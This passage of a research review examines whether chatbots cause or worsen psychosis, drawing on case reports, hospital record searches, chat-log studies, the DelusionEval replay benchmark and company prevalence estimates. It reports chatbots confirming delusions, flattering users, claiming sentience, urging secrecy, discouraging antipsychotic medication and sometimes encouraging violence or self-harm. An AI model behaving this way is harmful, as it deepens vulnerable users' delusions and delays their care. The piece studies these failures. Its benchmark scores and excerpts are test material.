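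Her delusions cleared on antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant she took for her attention disorder. She also went back to ChatGPT, now running on GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in touch with her brother, and she thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone.

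Ms A's two episodes allow a rough comparison. Both followed lost sleep, a prescribed stimulant and heavy chatbot use, but ChatGPT gave her little encouragement in the second. Pierre and colleagues accept that this supports the view that the chatbot's role was coincidental. But they conclude from the first episode's chat log that it "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming the delusion. Both could be right. Ms A could evidently relapse without a flattering chatbot, but people who have been psychotic once relapse more easily, and she had already formed the belief about her brother.

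### Drugs, sleep and a chatbot

In a London case, drug use was an even more obvious alternative explanation for the patient's psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who took psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights. He talked to ChatGPT at length, came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and later gave his doctors the transcript.

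ChatGPT told him he might be "a prototype for what's next". When he asked why he was in hospital, it said other people could mistake his experience for a crisis. It also sensibly advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release a two-hour recording of his thoughts.

In the emergency department, doctors prescribed the patient olanzapine, an antipsychotic. ChatGPT discouraged him from taking it, and he refused it, citing the chatbot's advice. No other psychiatric case report connects a message to an act so directly. He accepted the drug after the hospital detained him, so the advice delayed his treatment only briefly. Weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his chatbot use, he refused olanzapine again, so he might have refused it the first time without ChatGPT's advice.

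Shah and Morrin consider the recreational drugs the more likely cause of his illness and the chatbot one of several factors that may have affected its course. His recovery doesn't help separate the effects of the drugs from those of the chatbot, because the ward banned ChatGPT but the drugs had also worn off, he was sleeping again, and he was taking olanzapine.

Most of these reports mention lack of sleep, and heavy chatbot use could do harm by reducing sleep, whatever the chatbot writes. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes a 41-year-old man who had previously had a drug-induced psychosis. He was using cannabis and steroids, and he was sleeping very little because he was working longer and longer hours with AI. He called the police from a hotel, believing that unseen forces were targeting him for this work. The paper quotes no chatbot message telling him this, and the AI may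 have contributed only a theme for his fear and a reason to stay awake.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who stayed up for five hours at night talking to a chatbot. Her parents found thousands of messages going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested she had supernatural powers. By the time her parents took her to hospital, she had gone a week without sleep and was hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. She had relatives with mood disorders, had probably caught a virus and had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. About two months later she became depressed, and her doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder.

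The case that is hardest to explain without the chatbot may also involve undiagnosed bipolar disorder. In 2025 a Danish student in his twenties became manic and delusional, although he had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs and, according to his smartwatch, generally slept about eight hours a night. While working on his master's thesis, he had uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. Over the following weeks, the conversation turned to a secret resistance movement that could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT confirmed these beliefs and urged him to keep them from people who didn't understand him. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave. He then contacted several politicians, offering to help, much as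 Østergaard's invented patient had written to Gore.

Østergaard and the student's psychiatrist wrote up the case, and they agree with the student that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, though they concede that nobody can know what would have happened without it. Both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, another relative was dying, and many people with bipolar disorder have their first manic episode at about his age. His doctors had followed him for only seven months after discharge. The chat log, which his psychiatrist read in full, is good evidence that ChatGPT helped build the delusion, but it is much less certain that ChatGPT made him manic.

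### Psychosis after a change of diet

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who was not delusional when he stopped eating table salt. He had read about the harm salt does and decided to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, read that bromide could replace chloride, and for three months ate a bromide compound he got online instead of salt.

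Too much bromide can itself cause psychosis. In the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter remedies contained it, doctors thought it contributed to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. The man went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He then began to hallucinate and tried to escape. During a three-week stay, the bromide left his body and his symptoms improved. He remained well after stopping antipsychotics.

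The link from bromide to psychosis is well established, so the main uncertainty is what ChatGPT wrote. The man's doctors never saw the conversation, and they suspect that the answer concerned some other use of bromide, such as cleaning. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*, the company pointed to its terms, which say that its services are not meant for diagnosis or treatment. The man thought of the experiment himself, but ChatGPT seems to have suggested the bromide that made it dangerous. A doctor probably would have asked why he wanted to know, and ChatGPT seems not to have done so.

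### Two searches of hospital records

Doctors write case reports about patients they find unusual. Østergaard and two colleagues instead searched 10.7 million notes covering all 53,974 patients who had contact with one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 people. Two of the researchers independently judged whether each note was compatible with harm from chatbot use, and settled disagreements by discussion.

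They counted 38 such patients. Delusions were the main problem for 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six and eating disorders for five, with smaller numbers in other categories. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, such as for company or to understand their symptoms.

The method misses some cases and probably counts others wrongly. Nobody routinely asked these patients about chatbots, so a case could appear only if the subject came up and a clinician wrote it down. ChatGPT was the only product named in the search terms. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard called the 38 "the tip of the iceberg". But a note could count if it was merely compatible with harm. A delusion about a chatbot could qualify even if using the chatbot had not made the patient worse, and asking about suicide methods could qualify whatever the patient did with the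 answer. The undercount is probably the larger error, though nobody has measured either. Mentions of chatbots in the notes rose over the period, which Østergaard attributes partly to growing awareness among staff.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, ran a narrower search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. From 215,712 people who had received mental health care, they identified 73 with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. In 28 cases, the raters judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis. Another 17 patients had used a chatbot for something neutral, such as finding recipes. The remaining 28 had delusions that involved AI, but their notes recorded no chatbot use. Some of them may have used one without telling anyone, but AI can become part of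 a delusion without a long conversation.

Among the 28 patients whose psychosis had apparently worsened, the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and was the object of the delusion in six. They thought it had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. They put nobody in a separate category for harmful stories that patient and chatbot developed together. This is surprising, because the published logs of Brooks and the Danish student look very much like such stories. The raters were working from clinicians' notes, which probably didn't describe the conversations in enough detail to identify them.

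Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with eight of the 28 whose delusions merely involved AI and three of the 17 neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. Alternatively, doctors may ask more about recent habits during a first episode than after repeated relapses, because they are looking hard for a trigger. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, but chatbot use in general was growing over the same months, which could also explain the timing.

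Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarised a New York Times inquiry from that January, in which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described mostly bad experiences. In the previous year, a forensic psychiatrist in California had assessed about 30 people accused of violent felonies. She said chatbots had intensified the delusions of two of them before their crimes. A Vanderbilt psychologist reported seven patients in a year whose delusions had escalated.

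The clinicians who replied probably had more to report than those who didn't. Some of their patients also appear in other sources. The healthcare worker who believed her dead brother was contacting her is almost certainly Ms A, and the psychologist's seven patients may be among the Vanderbilt 28. The California figure is more useful because it counts cases out of a known total and concerns violence, but it is one doctor's judgement about a small and very unusual group.

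### Cause, worsening or content

Psychiatrists disagree about whether chatbots cause psychosis, worsen it, or only provide its subject matter, and they have little data on the question. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) included 119 articles, but only seven dealt with AI psychosis, and these were mostly conceptual.

Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, argue that the illness is familiar and only its content has changed. Patients have long believed that radio and television were sending them messages, and a patient today might believe the same of a chatbot. Caldwell and Ho's patient fits this reading well. If he had worked with radio transmitters, he might have thought that unseen forces were targeting him because of that work.

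Carlbring and Andersson acknowledge that the comparison is limited because books and films don't answer back. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, a 2026 review, adds that a chatbot's fluent replies encourage users to attribute intentions to it, whereas social media feeds lend themselves more to beliefs about surveillance. Soelberg noticed the glitch on television, but only ChatGPT could reply when he asked about it.

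Most of the clinical evidence, including 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, fits the view that chatbots worsen existing illness. They may also cause illness in previously healthy people, but the evidence for this comes from very few patients, of whom the Danish student is the best documented. Østergaard says people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder should be cautious about using chatbots even before the dispute is settled. That seems reasonable, since the advice requires only a plausible risk. A chatbot can also influence an act without causing the illness. Even if Shah and Morrin's patient would have become manic anyway, he might have taken his first dose of olanzapine sooner if ChatGPT had recommended it.

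If chatbots supply only the content of delusions, delusions about AI should replace delusions about other things, and the number of people becoming psychotic should not rise as more people use chatbots. Hospital statistics could test this, but they would reveal only a large effect. In a region that normally has 300 first episodes of psychosis a year, chance alone would commonly move that number up or down by about 17, so nobody would notice five extra cases.

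To show that chatbots make patients' illnesses worse, researchers would need dated logs, sleep records and repeated clinical assessments of the same patients. They could then check whether a patient became more convinced after an approving reply, or whether the patient's messages had already turned strange before it. Chatbot updates offer another test, because users don't choose when they happen. If existing heavy users had fewer relapses soon after a company replaced a sycophantic model with a more sceptical one, their illnesses alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. Ms A relapsed despite such a change, but she is one patient, and she had also stopped her antipsychotic.

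To test whether chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would have to recruit people who were well, record their sleep, drug use and any early symptoms, and follow them for years. They could then compare how often heavy users and similar people who used chatbots less fell ill. An ethics committee would not let them assign volunteers to a chatbot that flattered them for months. But they could take patients who already use chatbots heavily and randomly offer some a more sceptical chatbot, others help with stopping chatbot use at night, and a third group their usual care. If stopping at night prevented as many relapses as the sceptical chatbot, lost sleep would seem at least as important as what the chatbots write.

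## What the conversations contain

The dated logs that could help settle such questions are private, and chatbot companies seldom share them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations shared by 19 users who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Many of the 19 came from a support group, and Allan Brooks helped the researchers find participants. The press had already covered some of the participants, so the study overlaps with the cases described earlier, but it uses whole conversations, whereas reporters usually printed a few lines.

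In nine of the 19 logs, the user and the chatbot developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as a way to travel faster than light. Nine logs included long discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Six users invented rituals, including coded messages meant to carry their chatbot's personality into a new conversation. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of one of the characters. This log suggests that a user can stop treating a story as fiction while the chatbot keeps writing it, a possibility relevant to Gavalas's conversations, which Google described as role-play.

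### How the researchers labelled the messages

There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers defined 28 features, called codes, and had a language model check for them. One code covers messages in which the user shows delusional thinking, and another covers those in which the chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient. For each code, the model read a message with a few earlier ones for context, quoted any words that matched and gave a score from 0 to 10. A score at or above a set threshold counted as a match.

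Members of the team then labelled 560 messages, 20 for each code, without seeing the model's answers. The model's agreement with the majority of the human raters was 0.566 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.613 on a similar scale. Some of the disagreement must therefore come from the definitions, since sensible people can differ over whether a sentence is delusional or just mystical.

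The model missed only 8 of the 191 messages that the raters thought matched a code, but it flagged 116 that they thought did not. Most of the study's totals are therefore probably too high, some of them by a lot. The raters confirmed 13 of the 14 messages that the model had flagged as claims of sentience, but only 4 of the 13 it had flagged for telling users that they or their ideas had some grand significance.

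### Sentience, flattery and delusion

On average, 15.5% of a user's messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbot claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of its messages. The researchers averaged across users because one person's log contained 31% of all the messages. The 21.2% is one of the study's more reliable figures because the code for sentience claims did well in the check. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it.

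More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy, but the researchers defined this so broadly that it included ordinary encouragement and summaries of what the user had just said, both of which good listeners offer. The summaries alone appeared in 36.3% of chatbot messages. A common and more worrying pattern was for the chatbot to restate a user's remark, build on it, and then tell the user that the result was unique and had enormous implications. One user was told that an idea was the kind of thing that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The model flagged 37.5% of chatbot messages for such grand claims, but this is the code on which the raters rejected most of its judgements.

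Moore and colleagues also report that more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. This figure includes mystical themes such as "awakening" and messages that treat the chatbot as having feelings, such as a user asking it why it is angry. The 15.5% is closer to what a psychiatrist would mean by delusional thinking, although the study had no diagnoses to compare it with.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a companion paper, uses the same logs to study who influenced whom. Chatbots endorsed delusional claims in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. Part of this gap may exist because chatbots' replies are usually longer than the messages they answer, which leaves more room for such claims. The paper also compares a statistical model in which only users can influence chatbots with one in which each can influence the other and the chatbot's effect fades over time. The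 two-way model fitted far better. Its advantage on the standard test was 2,988, and anything above about 8 would be statistically significant.

The chatbot's earlier messages evidently help to predict the user's later ones. This does not prove that they changed the user's beliefs, because a worsening illness could make the user's messages increasingly strange while a sycophantic chatbot replied in kind. The size of the test result is also a poor measure of how strong the influence was, because with nearly 400,000 messages even a slight improvement in fit produces a huge number.

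A chatbot could have this kind of influence without having a goal of its own. In Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), Jared Moore, who led the log study, played down the idea of an "evil AI". He blamed a mismatch between what developers trained chatbots to be and how people use them. According to the article, these systems also have no way to slow a conversation that is getting out of hand.

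### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read every user message the model had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages and 82 of the 133 violent ones. For each confirmed message, they used the model's labels to see what the chatbot wrote within the next three messages.

After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain 66.2% of the time. It discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help 56.4% of the time, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. Its replies to violent messages were worse, discouraging violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraging or facilitating it in 33.3%.

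The first version of the paper gives the figure for encouraging violence as 33.3% in a chart but 17% in the main text. In their later summary, which cites the published conference paper, Moore and colleagues give 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement. The 17% was probably the discouragement figure, rounded and mistakenly given for encouragement.

Even the corrected figure is uncertain, because the researchers confirmed the users' messages by hand but relied on the model to label the chatbots' replies. In the earlier check, raters agreed with the model on only three of the ten messages it flagged as facilitating violence and three of the ten it flagged as discouraging violence. The labels may be more accurate for replies that directly follow a threat, but the true rates of both kinds of reply could be well below the published ones. Only two of the 19 users sent five or more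 of the violent messages, so the 33.3% may mostly reflect how chatbots answered two people. According to Futurism, Moore called conversations about self-harm and violence "edge cases" within the group.

In one published example, a user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, do it with her beside him. The chatbot encouraged him by treating the killings as a reasonable thing to do later, which strengthened an aim he already had. It gave him no practical help, though, and its suggestion might even have delayed him.

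Many of the users went through repeated crises while messaging. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that a crisis line number may not be enough for everyone, and suggest that trained responders could join a flagged conversation directly. This is another reason to give little weight to the referral counts that Google and OpenAI cite in their defence.

### Romance and long conversations

When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation also tended to be more than twice as long, though this doesn't establish that the chatbot's affection kept people talking.

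The calculation can't show whether affection makes people stay. The researchers compared messages at the same relative position in their conversations and counted how many messages followed. At the halfway point, 500 messages remain in a conversation of 1,000, but only 10 in a conversation of 20. The result therefore shows little more than that romantic messages are more common in long conversations. Affection might make people stay, but people who stay for other reasons might also eventually turn to romance, and loneliness could lead to both. Moore and colleagues say that these topics might promote heavy use or result from it. To find out which, researchers would have to randomly vary the warmth of the replies among willing users and compare how long they talked.

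The study also has no comparison group. If chatbots also claimed sentience in a fifth of their messages to 19 people who were happy with them, the 21.2% figure would not help explain why some conversations go wrong. The figure would look much more important if those chatbots almost never made such claims. Moore and colleagues caution that their codes describe what happened to these users and cannot be used to distinguish a delusional conversation from an ordinary one.

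How users entered the study also matters, because someone who joins a support group for people harmed by chatbots has already decided that a chatbot was at fault. The sample probably misses people who recovered quickly and blamed a lack of sleep, as well as people who still believe what their chatbot told them. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026) used interviews with nine users. Interviews can reveal feelings that a log leaves out, but these users had also identified themselves as having been through such a spiral. Neither study can be used to estimate how often these spirals happen to people who use chatbots.

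### Replaying the conversations to other models

In the log study, most of the messages whose model is known came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn from ChatGPT. To see whether other models would do better, Moore, Mock and colleagues replayed 589 excerpts from 18 users' logs to 16 models in *DelusionEval* (2026). Most excerpts were about 20 messages long. At each user message, they gave the new model the excerpt up to that point, with the original chatbot's replies presented as the new model's own. The new model wrote one reply, and GPT-5.1 judged whether it showed a particular behaviour. The researchers then discarded that reply and returned to the original transcript for the user's next message.

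The table gives the percentage of replies that showed each behaviour, in excerpts chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed sentience | Facilitated violence | Discouraged violence | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4 | 81.1 | 14.6 | 19.1 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7 | 45.4 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 30.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 1.2 | 13.9 | 0.7 | 51.0 | 70.0 |
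| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 12.3 | 27.3 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 32.1 | 50.2 | 4.6 | 14.9 | 37.4 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 62.3 | 66.2 | 14.9 | 20.6 | 37.4 |

The paper's headline score for delusional replies combines four behaviours: endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, claiming abilities the chatbot lacks and using mystical themes. The original transcripts scored 86.2%, compared with 50.3% for the rerun of GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Most of GPT-5.4's score came from mystical language, which appeared in 41.1% of the relevant replies. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion outright.

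The original transcripts score so high largely because of how the researchers chose the excerpts. For each behaviour, they took the tenth of excerpts in which the original chatbot had shown it most often, then picked clear examples by hand. Excerpts chosen this way would almost certainly score lower on a rerun even if the chatbot had not changed. GPT-4o had produced about 64% of the original material, yet it scored 36 points lower when rerun. Moore and colleagues add that the replay leaves out parts of the real product, such as its hidden instructions and its memory of other conversations, so the test may underestimate how often chatbots behave this way in actual use.

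A fairer measure of progress is the gap between the two reruns, 34.7 points in favour of GPT-5.4. The gap stayed above 33 points whichever user the researchers left out. The comparison may still favour GPT-5.4 somewhat, because most of the excerpts come from places where GPT-4o had gone wrong. A test built from GPT-5.4's own worst conversations might well expose other weaknesses. OpenAI made both the judge and the best-scoring model, and it helped fund the work, as did Google. In earlier checks, though, GPT-5.1 and a Gemini model agreed with human raters about equally well.

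Newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3% for delusional replies, and Grok 4.20 scored about 70%. A model with a low score can still be unsafe. A small Qwen model gave few delusional replies, but it discouraged harm in only 5% of the replies where the researchers looked for this.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this did not reliably help. When GPT-5.4 reasoned more, its delusional replies fell by only 2.6 points, which could be chance. The reasoning of a larger Qwen model suggests why this might not help. A user said she wanted to travel the world telling people to let their AIs choose a name. In its reasoning, the model treated the exchange, including her real travel plan, as creative writing in which its character could be "alive" through her love. It then told her that this was "the mission I was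 born for".

The replay can't show how the user would have reacted to a better reply. Suppose the researchers replayed the log of Marta, the invented bookkeeper who drove to an observatory. The original chatbot told her that a signal was waiting there, and she replied that she was packing. A new model might tell her that there was no signal and score well. But the next test item continues the original conversation, in which Marta was told about the signal and is packing. If she had received the new model's reply, she might have listened, argued or looked for a more agreeable chatbot. The scores therefore measure what a model would write at a given point in another chatbot's conversation, a point that its own conversations might never have reached.

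### The effect of a longer history

The main test used short excerpts, but the conversations that ended badly often lasted for weeks. Moore and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.4 the same excerpts with up to 400 of the preceding messages. With 350 added messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. With longer histories, it also gave delusional replies more often and discouraged violence less often.

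Some of the increase may come from a change in the sample. The researchers could add 350 messages only where that many existed, so the longer tests excluded shorter conversations. Users hundreds of messages into a conversation may well be more distressed, or express their distress less directly, than users near the start.

There is some evidence that long conversations do more than lead a chatbot to copy its own earlier lapses. When the researchers accounted for how often a behaviour had already appeared in the conversation, each extra 100 messages was still associated with about four points more delusional content, six points more romantic or friendly attachment and four points less discouragement of harm. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on facilitating harm.

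The added messages in *DelusionEval* were the user's own history with a chatbot that had often agreed with them, flattered them and claimed to be alive. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used unrelated mathematics, so their result doesn't contradict the effect of length here. A safety test that uses a single alarming message will therefore probably make a chatbot look safer than it would be for a user who has been talking to it for a month.

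### Tests with invented users

In a fully simulated test, a language model also plays the user. Sam Paech's Spiral-Bench, released in 2025, is one such test, and Moore and colleagues report that every model he tested reinforced delusions. The advantage of simulation over a replay is that the user responds to what the tested model has just written, so a tester can see whether the user stops pressing after a firm correction or continues for ten more messages.

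A simulated user has no illness, has not missed a night's sleep and has nobody at home trying to take the phone away. Moore and colleagues doubt that simulations can easily produce conversations as specific as those in their real logs. Simulations and real logs have different weaknesses, but both show models reinforcing delusions, which strengthens the finding somewhat. Neither method can show whether a real person would have believed the reply or acted on it.

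Most tests of either kind also send their messages through the developer interface (API) rather than the app that ordinary users see. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares the two in 56 test conversations of 20 turns each. The difference could matter because a company can give its app extra instructions, memory and safeguards, and can change them without changing the underlying model.

### GPT-4o's sycophantic update and its retirement

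OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model so flattering that users mocked it online, and it began withdrawing the update three days later. The company attributed the flattery to training that gave too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

The update can't explain most of the cases from that spring. Alexander Taylor died on the day OpenAI released it, after weeks of conversations about Juliet. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks began their conversations in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it. Moore and colleagues reran a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update, and it still scored about 50% for delusional replies. The update seems to have exaggerated a tendency that GPT-4o already had and kept afterwards.

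In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model, but within days it restored paying users' access to GPT-4o. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite a campaign by users who had grown attached to it. The replay results suggest that people who moved to GPT-5.4 got a considerably more cautious chatbot. People who moved to another company's product may not have, since Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions in 62.3% of its replies to the same excerpts, compared with 36.7% for GPT-4o.

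## How common such cases are

The people in the lawsuits, case reports and log studies came to notice because something had gone wrong, so their number can't show how common such cases are, however many more come forward. Calculating a rate requires the total number of people who used a chatbot over some period and the number of them who came to harm. A list of cases doesn't give the total number of users, and it includes only some of those harmed. Even a reliable rate wouldn't show how many of the same people would have come to harm without a chatbot, a number that is very large for suicide and psychosis.

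### What chance alone would produce

OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026. Worldwide, roughly 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect on anyone and its users were typical of the world's population, about 108,000 of them would still die by suicide each year, or some 2,000 a week. Many would have used ChatGPT within a few days of their deaths because they used it every week. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) gives a lower figure of more than 900 million weekly users in June 2026, which would imply about 81,000 deaths a year.

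The same calculation gives an even larger number for psychosis. In 2019, Jongsma and colleagues pooled studies from many countries and estimated about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. Among 1.2 billion people, that would be around 320,000 new cases a year.

ChatGPT's users are not typical of the world's population, so both totals are rough. The worldwide suicide rate includes small children, who very rarely kill themselves and seldom have accounts. Suicide rates also vary by country, and the rate in the United States is about 14 per 100,000. Age affects the two totals differently, because psychotic illness often begins in early adulthood, while suicide is more common among older people in many countries.

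People who confide in chatbots may differ from other users too. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) questioned 812 patients at a German psychotherapy clinic and found that 30.1% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Those who had were 35 years old on average, nine years younger than the rest, and a larger share were women. Women die by suicide less often than men in nearly every country, but people in psychotherapy are at higher risk than the general public. A proper base rate would account for these differences. It could easily be half or double the simple estimate, but even half would far exceed the number of publicised cases.

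Chatbot use is also so common that finding it in a particular case is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Design to Prevent Youth Mental Health Harms* (2026), an article by RAND researchers, cites a survey in which 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots and 19% said they used them for mental health advice. If chatbots had no effect on suicide, and teenagers who killed themselves were as likely as others to use them, nearly two in three of those who died would have used chatbots and about one in five would have used them for mental health advice.

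None of this rules out a chatbot's role in a particular case. If ChatGPT raised the suicide rate among its users by 1%, the 1,080 extra deaths a year would go unnoticed among 108,000, yet each of those families would be right to blame it. If it also prevented 1,080 other suicides, the total would not change. Both effects are plausible. Of the 121 patients in the German clinic who said they had used a chatbot in a personal crisis, 82 found it unhelpful and 39 found it helpful.

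Base rates matter much less when an act closely matches a chatbot's instructions, as when Thongbue Wongbandue set out for an address the chatbot had invented. For a suicide or a psychotic episode, evidence of the chatbot's influence has to be more specific than a prior conversation, such as logged advice to hide the plan from relatives.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

OpenAI can count conversations that never reach a court or a hospital. Its October 2025 report, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some people fell into more than one group.

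ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares amounted to about 560,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. With 1.2 billion users, the same shares would amount to 840,000 and 1.8 million. But OpenAI warned that its estimates might "change materially" and that later measurements might not be comparable, so the 2025 shares may not hold for 2026.

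To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of what counted as a sign of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and looked for matches in real ChatGPT conversations. It acknowledged that a system sensitive enough to catch most of these conversations will also flag harmless ones. When the events are rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. For example, if 500 out of a million users were in crisis, a detector that found 400 of them and wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the others would flag about 1,400 people, about 1,000 of them wrongly. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates, so the true shares could be well below the published ones. They could also be higher, since people can be psychotic or suicidal without it showing in their messages.

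Even if the estimates are accurate, they count people who showed signs of a crisis, whatever caused it. Someone who was already suicidal and opened ChatGPT to talk about it would be counted, even if the conversation helped. The psychosis figure isn't obviously high either, since about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, nearly five times the share that OpenAI flagged. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many people with schizophrenia are well in any given week or don't use ChatGPT, but they show that OpenAI could flag hundreds of thousands of users even if ChatGPT had made no one ill.

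A weekly share can't be turned into a yearly one without knowing how many people appear in more than one week. If 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if they were always the same people, to more than 60 million, if they were different people every week. Either total is far larger than the about 72,000 suicides a year that the worldwide rate would predict among 800 million people, so the great majority of the people OpenAI flagged must have survived the year.

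To estimate harm from these figures, one would at least need to know how often ChatGPT answered badly. OpenAI said its latest update had cut undesirable replies by about 65% both in conversations about suicide and in those about psychosis and mania, but it didn't say how common such replies had been before. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, acceptable replies rose from 27% with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 92% with the updated version. OpenAI had chosen those conversations because models were likely to fail them, so the 27% isn't an estimate of how often the August version answered ordinary users acceptably.

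### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined both sides of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers, a team based partly at Anthropic, were looking for what they called disempowerment, where a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values.

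The researchers mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or what they did afterwards. A small model screened out conversations where disempowerment was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". For false beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion in the conversation, such as the user's belief in a government plot against them, or had made up information.

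About one in 1,300 Claude conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for false beliefs. Severe forms of the other two kinds of disempowerment potential were rarer, though each still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs if its rate matched Claude's. That is a big assumption, because around 40% of the Claude conversations were about software, where even moderate problems were rare. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of disempowerment. A chatbot that people use less for programming and more for personal advice might well have a higher overall rate.

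The ratings are also less precise than the percentages suggest. When checked against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step. But a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one step, and the headline figure depends on the distinction between moderate and severe.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, or about one in 5,600, they seemed to have acted against their own values. To protect privacy, the researchers relied on model-written summaries of groups of similar conversations. In one group of about 50, users had come to believe in conspiracies, hidden surveillance or a conscious AI. Some appeared to have ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. According to the summary,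 the consequences included lost money, legal trouble and isolation.

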